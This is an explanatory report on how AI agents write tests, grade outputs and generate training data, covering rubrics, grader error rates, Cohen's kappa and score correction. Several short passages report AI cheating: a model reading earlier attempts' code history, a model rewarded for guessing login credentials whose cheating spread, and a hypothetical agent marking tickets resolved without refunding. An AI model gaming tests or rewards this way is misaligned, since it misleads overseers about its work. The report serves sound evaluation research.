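# AI agents that grade, test and generate data for AI models: what is automated, what stays human, and what goes wrong

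## The steps of an evaluation and data pipeline, and which of them agents now perform

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and scores the output. Developers run evaluations to find out what a new model can do and whether it is safe to release. Much of the same process also produces training data, since a scored answer can help train a model as well as measure one. A pipeline is the full series of steps: producing test items or training data, running a model on them, grading the results, and using the grades to make a decision or train a model.

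Until a few years ago, people did most of this work by hand. Now language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write test questions, mark answers, generate and filter training examples, and probe other models for dangerous behaviour. They increasingly work as agents, meaning models that act over many turns, call tools such as a database or a code interpreter, and adjust to what they find. This saves a lot of labour, but a company may now release a model, or train the next one, based on a score from another model, so someone has to know when that score is reliable.

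### One refund, step by step

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, includes a small example that shows the steps. A frustrated customer wants a refund from a shop, and a customer-service agent built on a language model must handle the request.

Before anyone writes a test, somebody has to decide what counts as handling a refund request well. Speed, the refund policy and the customer's mood can conflict, and two engineers who read the same specification may disagree about the awkward cases. Somebody also has to choose which cases to include. A team that tests only customers with valid claims may end up with an agent that refunds everybody. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search, and its team had to include questions that Claude should answer from memory to avoid producing a model that searches for almost everything.

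Then someone writes the *task*, a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Here the inputs might be the customer's first message, the order record and the shop's policy. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passes. The instructions should also make clear everything the grader checks. If the shop caps refunds at 100 dollars and nobody has told the agent, a good agent can fail. A reference solution, a known good answer that passes every check, shows that the task is solvable.

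The agent also needs an environment to act in, such as a copy of the shop's database and tools for verifying identity, looking up the policy and issuing a refund. A second language model often plays the customer. Each attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left by earlier attempts.

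A program called an evaluation harness then runs the agent and records what happens. Each attempt is a *trial*, and the team runs several because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It may differ from the outcome, for example if the agent writes that a refund is on its way but the database contains no refund.

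In the next step, a *grader* assigns a score or a pass/fail verdict. A grader can be code, a model or a person, and the refund example combines several. A *verifier*, a program that checks an output or the final state of the environment, checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. More code checks the transcript to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. This code can't assess whether the agent was considerate, so the example also uses a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and a *model grader*, a language model that applies them. The criteria are that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on what the policy lookup returned. The usual reason for using a model grader, according to the American research institute RAND, is that simple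 automatic measures are too naive for open-ended answers and human grading costs too much. An *agentic grader* takes several steps and uses tools before giving its verdict, so it could check the agent's claims against the order database.

A model grader also needs checking. Staff who know the shop's policy mark a sample of the same conversations, and their verdicts serve as *gold labels*, the standard for judging the grader. A false pass is a conversation that the grader accepts but staff reject, and a false fail is one that the grader rejects but staff accept. Grading by code can produce the same errors. On a flight-booking problem in a public test called τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the intended solution, but the test counted it as a failure.

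The team then has to interpret the grades. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 75% of trials. If trials are independent, the chance that three trials all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A shop whose customers expect reliable service should care about the 42%, while a programmer who can ask for three suggestions and keep the one that works may care about the 98%.

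A score may also be wrong, so Anthropic does not accept one until someone has read some of the transcripts. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader had rejected 96.12 because the answer key held 96.124991…. The researcher also found ambiguous instructions and tasks with a random element that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

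Automated safety tests at the British government's AI Security Institute produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, which is more than anyone can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* presents a case study of 6,390 transcripts, which the institute's team searched for refusals, broken tool calls and other faults. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has built AI tools that help its staff find and fix cases of cheating, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

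The last step is to use the results. The shop may release the agent or hold it back, or the developer may train the next version on the conversations that passed. Those conversations are *synthetic data*, which means data written by a model rather than collected from people, because one model played the customer and another wrote the replies.

### The same grader in a test and in training

In a test, the grader measures a model's performance. In training, it can select the examples a model learns from, or it can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts a task many times and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The same grading software can do all three jobs, but its mistakes have different consequences in each.

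If 700 of 1,000 refund conversations are good, and a grader passes all 700 plus 15 of the 300 bad ones by mistake, the team sees a pass rate of 71.5% instead of the true 70%. In a measurement, this error does little damage, and the team can regrade the stored transcripts once somebody spots the fault.

Now suppose that in those 15 conversations the agent marked the ticket as resolved without paying the refund, and that the grader checked only the ticket. If the grader's verdicts are used as the reward in training, this trick earns the same reward as an honest refund for less work. Training then makes the trick more common, so a grader that was wrong about 15 conversations in the first round may be wrong about hundreds later. If the grader is used to filter training data, it lets the 15 conversations in as examples of good service. False fails also do harm, because they remove unusual but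 valid solutions from the data. A team can correct a test score after the fact, but fixing the grader does not undo what a model has already learned from it.

Small errors can also make a test misleading if they affect some models more than others. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found several tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required a higher one. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

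Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the testing report released with those models in September, describes a case from training. Some environments used to train the model to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related cheating then turned up in environments outside that training set. Anthropic audited every environment in its computer-use collection and removed the faulty ones to fix the problem for later training runs.

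### From model-written questions to agents that run the test

Three papers published within about half a year introduced the main methods. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions about traits such as flattery and the desire for self-preservation. Human raters agreed with 90 to 100% of the answer labels. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues brought model judgments into training. Their model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of principles. A model then compared pairs of answers, replacing human raters as the source of the reward for harmlessness. Model grading became a standard way to compare chatbots after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had OpenAI's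 GPT-4 judge answers to 80 two-part questions and found that it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

Each of those methods automated one or two steps of a procedure that researchers had laid out in advance. Agents can now carry out several steps in a row. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), from Anthropic, describes an agent that receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. To check the agent, the researchers used models in which they had deliberately implanted a behaviour. The agent's tests distinguished these from ordinary models in 88% of runs, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, gives a more everyday example. Over several sessions, Claude had built a pipeline that tests how well models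 write long fiction in a given user's style. When it later resumed the work, it renewed a login, installed a missing program, started the test on four versions of a model and added error handling after a crash. Its only obvious mistake was to kill its own command line, from which it recovered. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, survey systems that update a model from data it generated and from its own feedback, with little or no human input.

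### Who performs which step

In published accounts, people still mostly choose the question, and models produce and sort most of the evidence. In *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, experts first settle the claim under test, the success criteria and the rubrics, and software then scans long transcripts for evidence to show them. The table shows how the steps are divided between people and models. Most of its entries come from Anthropic, which publishes a good deal about its procedures, and other laboratories may divide the work differently. A dash means that these accounts don't describe that arrangement.

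| Step | Commonly automated | Automated with human review | Normally decided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | – | – | Experts set the claim and the success criteria in the method presented at ICML |
| Writing tasks | – | Staff draft tasks with Claude Code and submit them for review, as Anthropic's guide recommends | Domain experts and product teams contribute most tasks at Anthropic |
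| Building the environment | A second model plays the customer, in Anthropic's guide | Claude builds and repairs a pipeline in staff coding sessions, in Anthropic's June card | A dedicated team owns the core infrastructure at Anthropic |
| Running the model | Automated safety tests yield thousands of transcripts at the UK AI Security Institute | – | – |
| Grading | A model grader marks 1,220 runs of a test for malicious coding requests, in Anthropic's June card | Experts calibrate model graders, in Anthropic's guide | Experts supply the gold labels, in Anthropic's guide |
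| Analysing results | Software monitors most internal use of a new model, in Anthropic's June card | AI tools help evaluators find and fix cheating at CAISI | Experts read hundreds of transcripts, in Anthropic's September card |
| Deciding on release | – | A model checks the draft safety assessment against staff discussions, in Anthropic's June card | The company weighs its own and outside tests, in Anthropic's September card |
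| Using results and data in training | Models generate synthetic data, in Anthropic's September card | Researchers review model-written summaries of training transcripts, in Anthropic's June card | Paid workers choose between answers, in Anthropic's September card |

The human review in the third column can be limited. For the June models, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and had two older Claude models summarise them and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Several researchers then looked through the summaries and related transcripts. A person is unlikely to see behaviour that the summarising model leaves out. For the September models, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, and the experts themselves read hundreds.

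## Choosing a grader: code, a single model call, or an agent with tools

Anthropic advises developers to pick the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grader that suits the task, trying code first and then a single call to a language model. An agent with tools makes sense when the answer alone doesn't contain enough evidence to judge it. People can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends them mainly for checking the automated graders.

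Small differences in grading cost add up. A team pays once to write a question but pays for grading every time it reruns the test, as Albert points out in *Building evals* (2024), a tutorial for developers who use Claude.

### Code checks and verifiers

The simplest grader compares an output with a stored answer. In one of Albert's examples, Claude has to work out how many legs an animal has and reply with only a number. One of the animals is a fox that lost a leg, magically grew it back and gained another. A line of code checks whether the reply is "5" and returns pass or fail. The check costs almost nothing to run, and the same reply always gets the same result.

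The method depends on the strict instructions, since an answer of "five legs" would fail. Albert suggests redesigning questions so that code can grade them, for example by making them multiple choice. That can change what the test measures, because picking the right diagnosis from four options is easier than coming up with it.

A verifier can inspect the result of an agent's actions. In an example from Anthropic, a coding agent must fix a login system that accepts empty passwords. Tests try to log in with an empty password and with a missing one, and another check looks for a blocked attempt in the security log. Anthropic advises against requiring a particular sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect.

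Code suits tasks whose correct result can be defined exactly in advance. Its typical error is to fail a good answer written in an unexpected form, such as the rounded number in CORE-Bench.

### A model with a reference answer

Another of Albert's test questions is a request to email Jane about a meeting. Claude has no email tool in this test, so it should decline, and it may offer a draft. A string comparison can't recognise every way Claude might word that.

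Albert therefore gives a model grader two inputs, the answer and a short description of what makes an answer correct. The grader reasons about the answer, then writes "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed format, which ordinary code extracts and counts. Grading each answer takes one model call. The description can also supply facts that the grader lacks. For a question about who won the 2024 Super Bowl, for example, the description names the winner.

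This method suits questions whose correct answer can be worded in different ways. Unlike code, the grader may give different verdicts on the same answer. It may also make up reasons for a verdict when it has too little information, so Anthropic suggests letting it answer "Unknown".

### A rubric, scored item by item

A single verdict on a long answer doesn't show which part went wrong. Albert's test also includes a request for a workout with at least 50 repetitions of pulling exercises for the legs, at least 50 for the arms, and ten minutes of core exercises. A rubric can split this request into separate criteria. The grader receives the request, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Code then combines the verdicts.

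*Autorubric* (2026), which presents software for this kind of grading, describes a set of 65 research questions, each with about 14 pass/fail criteria. Core findings have a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and optional details 1. The table applies those weights to two imaginary workout plans.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 repetitions of pulling exercises for the legs | 3 | Pass | Pass |
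| At least 50 repetitions of pulling exercises for the arms | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| Ten minutes of core exercises | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| No other substantial exercises | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| States how long to rest between sets | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| **Weighted average** | | 75% | 92% |
| **All criteria must pass** | | Fail | Fail |

The weighted average is the total weight of the criteria that passed, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Plan A scores 9/12 and plan B scores 11/12. If every criterion has to pass, both plans fail. A team could also combine the rules by requiring the three criteria of weight 3 and averaging the rest. Plan B would then pass and plan A would not.

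Plan B did everything the user asked. Nobody mentioned rest periods, so the last criterion is a mistake in the rubric. It lowers plan B's score by eight percentage points under the weighted average, but makes the plan fail under the stricter rule.

Some rubrics also use negative weights, so that a serious fault cancels credit earned elsewhere. In an example from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), an answer earns 50 of 60 possible points and then loses 30 for one fault, leaving a score of 33%.

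Fine adjustments to the weights may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports an experiment that changed how the criteria were weighted and grouped but kept the criteria and verdicts the same. No scheme gave consistently better results, which suggests that the wording of the criteria matters more. However, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that equal weights treat a verdict on tone as being as dependable as one on length, although a model grader can judge length much more reliably.

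A rubric can be useful even when code could check the final answer. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI systems on 123 financial research questions. One question asks what share of American social media advertising revenue went to Meta in 2025. The answer is 72.45%, but the rubric also gives points for finding the right documents and extracting the right figures. Across all the systems, 17% of correct answers lacked some of the required evidence, and a check of the final answer alone would have given them full marks.

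However, the criteria in that rubric overlap, so the weighted average can count one mistake four times. An agent that misreads one of Meta's quarterly figures loses 30 points for the figures and another 30 because the sum, the percentage and the final answer are then wrong too.

### When every criterion has to pass

The choice between an average and an all-criteria rule can change a score greatly. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), whose company Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, defend the all-criteria rule for legal work. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an agent reviews the contracts of a company that is up for sale and writes a memo on the risks, and a grader marks the memo on 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight out of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change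 the price or come to light after the deal has closed.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) shows the effect on 120 unpublished Harvey tasks. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result of any model, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but passing only 27.1% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.3% of the tasks. The two models differ by 1.7 percentage points in criteria met and by 10.8 in tasks passed.

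The strict rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Harvey's published tasks have about 60 criteria each. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, flawless work would have only about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of passing all 60. A single bad criterion is worse, since it can make a task impossible to pass. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its unpublished tasks before the November results.

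Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet a rule that requires every criterion to be met gives both zero. A weighted average is therefore more useful for tracking progress, while a client deciding whether to rely on the work wants something closer to the strict rule.

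The scoring rule can change which model wins. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the higher weighted score, at 87.6% against 85.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol fully satisfied more questions, 71.5% against 69.1%. Missing answers explain much of this disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol had no valid result for six questions and Opus 5 for one, and each scored zero. When the average includes only questions with valid results, GPT-5.6 Sol also leads on the weighted score, by about 90% to 88%.

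### One call or many

A team can apply a whole rubric in one call or make a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls cost more, but Anthropic recommends a separate grader for each aspect of a task. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared these two methods and three more elaborate ones.

Dev and colleagues used five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to grade four collections of work that experts had already scored: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology techniques, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The table shows how far the grader's score was from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale and averaged over the five models. A dash means they did not report that combination.

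| Method | What the grader does | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | Applies the experts' rubric in one call | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| List of items | Marks each item in a separate call; code adds up the marks | – | – | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | Applies smaller criteria that another model derived from the rubric, with weights tuned on synthetic examples | 15.6% | 25.7% | – | – |
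| Metaprompting | Applies a more detailed rubric that a model rewrote | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| DSPy prompt optimisation | Follows instructions that software tuned on synthetic examples | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on everything except the biology answers, where experts had listed up to 22 items to look for. Separate calls helped the weaker graders there. They cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 26.3% to 15.5%. The error of the larger GPT-4.1 rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, but that difference could be chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble keeping track of many criteria at once.

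The methods that did worst used software to rewrite the experts' rubric or to tune the grader on synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the extra detail added noise and that the tuned graders fitted the synthetic examples too closely. The study therefore supports leaving a good rubric alone more strongly than it supports putting every criterion into one call. Its five models are now old, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A team with a current model can settle the question by trying both methods on a sample of its own work.

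### Choosing the better of two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is easier than scoring each answer separately when quality has no natural scale, such as when two summaries are both accurate but read differently.

A pairwise comparison shows only which answer is better, so both could still be unacceptable. The number of calls also rises quickly as models are added. Comparing ten models with one another takes 45 calls per question, while scoring each one separately takes ten. The order of the two answers can also influence the verdict.

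### Graders that gather evidence

All the model graders described so far judge only the material they are given. When Vals AI ran the Harvey tasks, it found that Harvey's grading software was dropping tracked changes from Word files, so the graders could not see which text an agent had inserted or deleted. In the refund example, a grader that reads only the conversation can't tell whether the customer got any money.

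An agentic grader chooses something to check, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and decides whether to check something else or give its verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, January 2026) divides these graders into three stages of development. Graders in the first stage follow a fixed procedure, those in the second choose their steps according to what they find, and the most advanced can also revise their own rubrics. The survey predicts that such graders will be more robust than a single model call, but warns of higher costs, delays and new security risks.

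A heavily revised version of the survey by You et al., published in November, defines agentic graders more narrowly. Giving several models different job titles and letting them vote no longer counts. In at least one step, the grader has to obtain evidence, verify something specific or reassess another grader's findings, and the verdict has to use the result. The survey also compares five agentic graders with three that reason about the answers but use no tools or other agents. The comparison used three collections of paired answers, and the graders had to pick the better answer in each pair.

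| Share of correct choices | TIR-Judge (agentic) | Four other agentic graders | Three non-agentic graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which was trained to decide when to use tools, did well throughout. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the other four agentic graders did worse than every non-agentic one. The comparison has two weaknesses. The graders were small and built on different models, so the agentic design is only one of the differences between them. The pairs of answers were also fixed text, whereas agentic graders are meant for cases where important evidence lies outside the text. You et al. call for tests designed for such cases.

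Results on research agents, where evidence matters more, are also discouraging. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether model graders could detect faults planted in such agents' work. The best grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex, found 54.5% of the errors in tool use and 47.5% of those in the final reports. Graders had particular trouble noticing when the evidence did not support a claim.

More steps also make grading more expensive. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grader joins a simulated world as an extra character and tests another agent by interacting with it. It can run up to 50 rounds of tool use each time the simulator calls on it, while an ordinary model grader needs one call for the whole verdict. Each round can also introduce a mistake. You et al. note that a grader may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output and still produce a verdict that looks well supported.

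An agentic grader is worth the expense when nobody can predict which evidence will matter, such as when it has to explore a new app to find out whether it works. If the missing evidence is always the same database record, a few lines of code can fetch it and pass it to an ordinary model grader. A paper by You et al. recommends starting with a light check and adding tools, more agents or a human reviewer only when the evidence is weak.

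### Model graders compared with people

The best argument for model graders is that the realistic alternative is often no grading. Vals AI tested 44 models on its 120 legal tasks. At 60 criteria per task, that makes about 317,000 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a lawyer would need more than two and a half years of full-time work, and would have more to grade whenever a developer released a new model.

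Dev and colleagues paid administrative assistants 60 dollars an hour to grade 47 essays each, which took about five hours and cost 300 dollars per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for 19 cents. Even at typical crowdsourcing rates, a person would have cost about 400 times as much as GPT-4.1.

Human grades are not perfectly reliable either. Anthropic lists fatigue and differences between reviewers among the drawbacks of having people read transcripts. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, two people disagreed about which chatbot answer was better in roughly one case in five. A model grader that disagrees with a person that often may be doing about as well as a second person would.

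In RAND's study, GPT-4.1 came three percentage points closer than the assistants to the experts' essay scores. On the biology answers, it led research assistants with little training in biology by 1.5 points, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each comparison involved only three people, and Dev and colleagues calculated that both samples were too small to detect differences of this size reliably.

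None of those people were experts, so the study doesn't show that a model can replace a biologist or an experienced essay marker. The 19 cents also excludes the cost of the experts' scores, which Dev and colleagues needed to measure GPT-4.1's accuracy.

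## Measuring how often a grader is wrong, and correcting the scores it gives

Comparing a grader's verdicts with gold labels shows how often the grader is wrong and lets a team correct the grader's scores for thousands of outputs nobody has checked. Published evaluations usually skip this and report only the share of outputs that the grader passed, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

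### Comparing the grader with people

The procedure starts with a random sample of outputs. For the refund agent, a team might draw 200 conversations and have staff label them. The staff should not see the grader's verdicts first, because they might defer to the grader in doubtful cases. The team then counts the four possible combinations of staff label and grader verdict, shown here with invented numbers.

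| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff pass** | 150 | 15 (false fails) | 165 |
| **Staff fail** | 15 (false passes) | 20 | 35 |
| **Total** | 165 | 35 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the staff on 170 of the 200 conversations, or 85%. Its pass rate of 82.5% is exactly right, because the false passes and false fails cancel out. But it catches only 20 of the 35 bad conversations.

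The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, here 150/165, or 91%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 20/35, or 57%. The grader wrongly fails the other 9% of good conversations (false fails) and wrongly passes the other 43% of bad ones (false passes).

A team should report both rates because the errors cancel only for this mix of good and bad conversations. Suppose the next version of the agent handles only 60% of requests well. If the error rates stay the same, the grader will pass 91% of the good conversations and 43% of the bad ones, and report a pass rate of about 72%.

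A good agent produces few failures, which makes the TNR hard to measure. The 57% comes from only 35 conversations, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points. The team could look for more failures among the conversations that the grader rejected, but that sample would contain too many of the failures that the grader caught. The TNR would then look too high unless the team weighted the results to match the original proportions of accepted and rejected conversations.

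*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tests how well models explain jokes, with GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o matched 92% of 300 expert judgments. It failed 6.5% of the explanations that experts accepted and passed 14.8% of those they rejected, so its scores are somewhat too generous.

Gold labels also contain errors. For the reasoning test in *Watson & Holmes* (2026), five people independently graded sample answers. They gave exactly the same grade as each other 88.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 gave the same grade as a person almost as often, 87.4% of the time. The 87.4% may be slightly too high, because it is the result for the best of five grading methods compared on those same answers. A team that tries several prompts should set aside some labelled outputs for the final measurement.

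Software can also corrupt a label after a person has produced it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-checking system that recorded a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the annotator's file. The agent under test found that one such contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the grader used the faulty label and marked the agent's correct answer as wrong.

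Faulty labels distort the scores of good models most, because those models make few real mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures for testing image recognition. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48% of the apparent errors were on pictures whose labels an audit had flagged as wrong. It is therefore worth having someone read the cases where the grader and the gold label disagree before concluding that the grader is wrong.

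### Cohen's kappa

Two markers who both pass most outputs will often agree by chance, so 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In the refund example, the staff and the grader each pass 82.5% of conversations. If the grader chose which conversations to pass at random, both would pass the same conversation 68% of the time (0.825²) and both would fail it 3% of the time (0.175²), so they would agree on about 71% of conversations.

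Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48, so the grader achieves just under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Kappa also depends on how common good outputs are, so it can make a decent grader look poor. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models searched privacy policies for contradictions, which they found in only about 11% of cases. Pairs of models agreed about 89% of the time on average, yet a version of kappa for three raters was 0.48. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its samples deliberately contain far more of one label than the other.

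Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing between graders by the average of TPR and TNR. If the two rates stay the same, this average does not change with the proportion of good outputs. The refund grader scores 74%, while a grader that passes everything scores 50%.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments. The graders had to pick the better of two answers in pairs from MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. The labels in MT-Bench are experts' preferences between chatbot answers. In JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

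| Benchmark | Pairs | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

The gap is raw agreement minus kappa, with both on a scale of 0 to 100. On MT-Bench, the gap was at least 34 points for every grader, including the newest. A grader with 85% agreement there typically had a kappa of about 0.48, the same numbers as in the refund example.

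Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they estimate at one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better, or tie. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement with a chance level of one third gives a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Rarely recognising ties would then lower a grader's kappa but not its agreement figure.

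The graders' rankings changed considerably between benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 graders moved by at least four places, although Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, second and first on the three benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because the graders' kappas on MT-Bench are so close that a tiny difference can change a rank. But the benchmarks also test different abilities, and a grader that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting a wrong proof. A team choosing a grader therefore needs labels from its own task or a similar one.

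Norman and colleagues also had 17 of the graders judge the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It was also the most biased by the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen chose one position in 69% of cases. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed 37% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern, with a repeatability of 0.988 and one position winning 62.5% of the time. Getting the same verdict again is therefore poor evidence that the verdict is right. Longer answers had almost no advantage with any of the 21 graders.

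Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone about to deploy a grader report kappa, show each pair in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Their results may understate what current models can do, because the newest graders they tested date from March 2026, and they switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in models that offer it to keep the comparison even.

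Graders do much better when they have a reference answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two models sorted 1,770 answers into three classes, and their agreement with a strict text-matching program gave kappas of 0.94 and 0.93. Most disagreements came from answers the program could not read, for example because the agent had put its answer in bold.

### A grader that approves almost everything

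In *Beyond Consensus*, a study from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both error rates on a task with no reference answer. They gave 14 models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback that would help each student fix the program. Each model then graded the feedback, including its own. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and the work for five of those models took about 200 hours. The experts rejected feedback that suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

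Most of the 14 graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other grader.

Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while a program that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the grader higher, at 60.5% compared with 50% for the program.

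Combining the graders helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any feedback that at least four graders objected to, they caught 31% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best number.

The study covers one task, and its newest models are from 2025, so a current grader may well be stricter. The study's error rates still show how a lenient grader affects a score.

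### Correcting the score

Let *p* be the true pass rate and *q* the rate that the grader reports. The grader passes a share TPR of the good outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones, so on average

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

If a grader has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, a model with a true pass rate of 50% gets a reported pass rate of 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 85.5%. If the true rate rises to 60%, the reported rate rises to 87.6%, so a ten-point gain looks like a gain of about two points. The table compares this lenient grader with a stricter one.

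| True pass rate | Reported by the lenient grader (TPR 96%, TNR 25%) | Reported by the stricter grader (TPR 96%, TNR 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 87.6% | 61.6% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

A model that never succeeds would still score 75% with the lenient grader. A model that always succeeds would score only 21 points higher, which makes real improvements easy to miss.

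A team that knows both rates can work backwards. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

q = (1 − TNR) + p × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For a reported 85.5%, the formula gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or 0.105 / 0.21, which is the true 50%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders and add a confidence interval.

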